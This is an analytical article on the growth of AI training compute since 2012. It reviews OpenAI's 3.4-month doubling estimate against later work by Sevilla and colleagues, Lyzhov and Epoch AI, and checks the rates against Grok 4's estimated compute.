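In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez divided the history of training compute into four stages. Before 2012 few researchers used GPUs for machine learning, which made results like those on the chart hard to achieve. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, because few laboratories had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster. Researchers usually gave each chip a different share of the training examples, but adding more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017 they raised that limit with much larger batches of examples, methods that train many networks side by side, specialised chips and faster connections between chips. Cheaper hardware helped throughout, but in OpenAI's view the main driver was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel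 and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI's worked examples support this. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for about five and a half days. Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project in which one network designed others, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. By OpenAI's hardware method, it took about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. The larger number of chips contributed a factor of 400, longer training a factor of five and faster chips a factor of 2.7, so extra chips account for about 70% of the doublings. But the project trained 12,800 candidate networks, and OpenAI counted them all as one result, although it ignored ensembles elsewhere. Training thousands of small networks side by side is much easier than spreading one network over hundreds of chips. Part of the rise therefore came from a broader definition of a single training run.

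Later cost estimates support the other half of the explanation. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch estimates that compute for notable models grew 4.4-fold a year, so rising costs would account for about 60% of the doublings in compute, though the two figures cover different sets of models. In the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the compute of frontier language models rises fivefold, which raises the share to nearly 80%. The remaining growth, about 1.4-fold a year, is close to the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch reports for the period since 2023.

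Explaining the break by willingness to spend, though, comes close to restating the trend. Price-performance did not improve faster after 2012, so the much faster growth in compute had to come mostly from bigger budgets and longer training runs. This leaves open why people became willing to pay. An earlier shortage of hardware can't be the whole reason, because Google had used about three times AlexNet's compute on a language model in 2007, and AlexNet ran on two graphics cards made for video games.

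In 2024, Epoch AI tentatively suggested that machine-learning experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the compute available. Once developers realised that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, gave better results at larger scale, they could expand quickly on small but growing GPU clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. This explanation fits the 2007 and 2012 examples better than the addendum's because it treats the lack of a method worth scaling up as the main limit before 2012.

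### Whether the break came in 2010 or 2012

The break falls exactly at AlexNet, where the addendum's older systems meet the 2018 sample, and OpenAI did not estimate its date from the data. The 2018 sample included only systems that used a lot of compute for their time. Several of the older systems did not, and that difference alone would make compute appear to jump in 2012.

Sevilla and colleagues argue for placing the break in 2010. AlexNet was large, trained on GPUs and far better than traditional methods, but earlier systems had some or all of these features. Researchers had proposed GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. A Stanford group trained a network with 100 million adjustable numbers on GPUs in 2009. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and greatly improved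 on the previous best MNIST results. In speech recognition, the view that deep learning would bring major advances became dominant between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition.

OpenAI's chart includes Cireşan's 2010 network, but places it among the last points of the first era. The two groups also disagree about GPUs, which OpenAI calls uncommon before 2012 and Sevilla and colleagues call "already common" by 2010. Sevilla and colleagues cite five papers from 2005 to 2011 as examples, which fits OpenAI's description better. Their case for a 2010 start still holds up without that claim, since a new approach can start before most researchers adopt it.

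The choice of year hardly affects the growth rates. When Sevilla and colleagues moved the break from 2010 to 2012, the doubling time before it shortened by less than two months, and the doubling time after it rose from 5.6 to 5.7 months. They also found no noticeable jump in compute at the transition, although their fitted lines do not quite meet. The later line starts about five times higher than the earlier one ends if the break is in 2010, and about thirty times higher if it is in 2012. Individual systems are scattered widely enough to hide either gap, but the smaller gap is a reason to prefer 2010.

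The largest training runs began growing rapidly later than either date. In Epoch's table, no system exceeded Google's 2007 language model until another Google language model reached 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP in January 2013. The record was 3.4 × 10^18 in June 2014, then rose about 1,900-fold in 27 months, to 6.6 × 10^21 for Google's translation system in September 2016. This rise matches the period when, by OpenAI's account, laboratories learned to train on tens and then hundreds of chips. AlexNet was not an especially large run itself, but it may have persuaded people that large runs were worth attempting.

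### How fast compute grew after 2012

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time holds up well for the years it covered. Sevilla and colleagues fitted 31 systems from the same period, about twice as many as OpenAI had, and got 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. When they extended the data to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. They considered two explanations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large, expensive systems may have appeared in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, while the rest continued as before. In the second case, OpenAI would have mixed two trends and got a line that was too steep.

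| Doubling time in months | AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Both periods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale systems | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale systems (from 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation, partly because some companies had begun spending far more than earlier trends would suggest. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. But they picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

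Neither explanation fits the table well. In every row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half, which is possible only if the level of compute fell in between. For all systems together, the second fitted line starts at about a twentieth of the level where the first one ends. Fitting regular and large systems separately reduces the drop to about fivefold for the regular ones, but the large ones still show a drop of about thirtyfold. A few enormous runs in 2017 seem to have distorted the fits. The large-scale trend also predicted later growth poorly. If the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 10.7 months from GPT-3 onward, as that trend implied, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about a thirtieth of the compute used for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released that month.

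Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that growth had slowed. He counted about ten doublings in the size of the largest training runs from 2015 to 2018, and less than one from 2018 to 2021, consistent with the 1.5-fold rise from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. Keeping up with OpenAI's trend would have required an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3, which he estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The figure of 100 is, if anything, too low, because a 3.4-month doubling starting from AlexNet would have reached over 1,000 times GPT-3's compute by spring 2021. His cost estimate suggests why growth slowed, since nobody in 2021 was willing to spend that much on one model.

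### The effect of AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase and Lyzhov's objection both depend on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master used most of their training compute to generate training data by simulating games. Including them makes growth at the frontier look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

Epoch's table now lists AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's estimate. Epoch may have stopped counting the simulated games. If the lower figure is right, training compute rose only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months, and GPT-3 used about 480 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

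However, the evidence for fast growth before 2017 does not depend on AlphaGo Zero. Google's translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, a doubling every 3.5 months. That estimate is uncertain because OpenAI multiplied it by about 30 to allow for the larger dataset behind the production version. Epoch's figure is nearly the same. The estimate for Neural Architecture Search needed no such adjustment and gives a doubling every four months.

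The slowdown also remains after the change, but it is milder. Compute doubled about every eight months from the translation system to GPT-3. In 2024, Epoch left out both AlphaGo programs and still found that frontier growth had slowed, to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Lyzhov was right that compute had stopped growing at OpenAI's rate, but the near standstill he described depends heavily on how one counts AlphaGo Zero.

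### Current rates and a check against Grok 4

Recent estimates mostly agree that training compute doubles every five to seven months. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010, which means doubling every 5.6 months. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch estimates about fivefold growth a year (with a 90% interval of four to six), which means doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold growth for the most compute-intensive models, but its chart uses Epoch's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

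*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve frontier models from 2012 to 2026 and finds slower growth, 3.5-fold a year. Its first and last values, about 10^17 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, imply 4.8-fold a year, so the lower rate probably depends on which models it includes between them.

It is harder to tell whether this growth continued into 2026, because developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough detail for an estimate. In July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, a year after the model's release. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, each record run must use a larger share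 of the world's AI chips or last longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, provides a simple check on the addendum's two growth rates. The table shows the training compute that different growth rates would have produced by July 2025. OpenAI never extended its trend line that far, so the comparison tests how well a rate describes long-run growth, not how well OpenAI forecast it.

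| Starting point | Doubling time | Compute by July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24 months (Moore's law) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 13 million times too low |
| AlexNet | 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues) | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 times too low |
| AlexNet | 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP | 35,000 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's estimate | 3.4 months | 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP | 50,000 times too high |
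| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch's current estimate | 3.4 months | 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP | 200 times too high |

Training compute rose about a billionfold from AlexNet to Grok 4. That is 30 doublings in under 13 years, or one every 5.1 months. Moore's law would have produced about six doublings, and OpenAI's rate would have produced 45. OpenAI was therefore right that compute was growing much faster than Moore's law, but its rate was much too fast to last. Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero gives a training run in mid-2025 as large as the one *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* projects for 2035 if current growth continues.

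### From compute to "AI performance"

A month after the addendum appeared, *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, repeated the addendum's figures in a slightly different form. It said that before 2012 "AI results closely tracked Moore's Law, with compute doubling every two years". Jack Clark, who co-wrote the addendum, was on the AI Index's steering committee. OpenAI had written that results "roughly track" Moore's law, using "results" to mean points on a chart of compute. The AI Index put its sentence under the heading "Technical Performance", where readers could easily take "AI results" to mean how well AI systems worked.

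Some coverage presented the trend in computing power as a trend in AI performance. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2019 AI report tracks profound growth* correctly described it as a trend in computational power. But the headline of IP Carrier's *AI Performance Now Exceeds Moore's Law Rates* (2019) made it about performance, although the article gave the figures for compute. ZME Science's *AI is outpacing Moore's Law* said that the performance of AI algorithms seemed to have outpaced Moore's Law. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) went furthest, writing that AI performance had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since.

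OpenAI's data can't support that claim, because they contain no measurements of performance. The AI Index's highlights describe remarkably rapid progress on some language tests and weaker results on tests of reasoning, and no single doubling time could summarise both. Epoch combines many tests into one capabilities index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. The scale of such an index is partly a matter of convention, but scores on this one have not doubled every few months.
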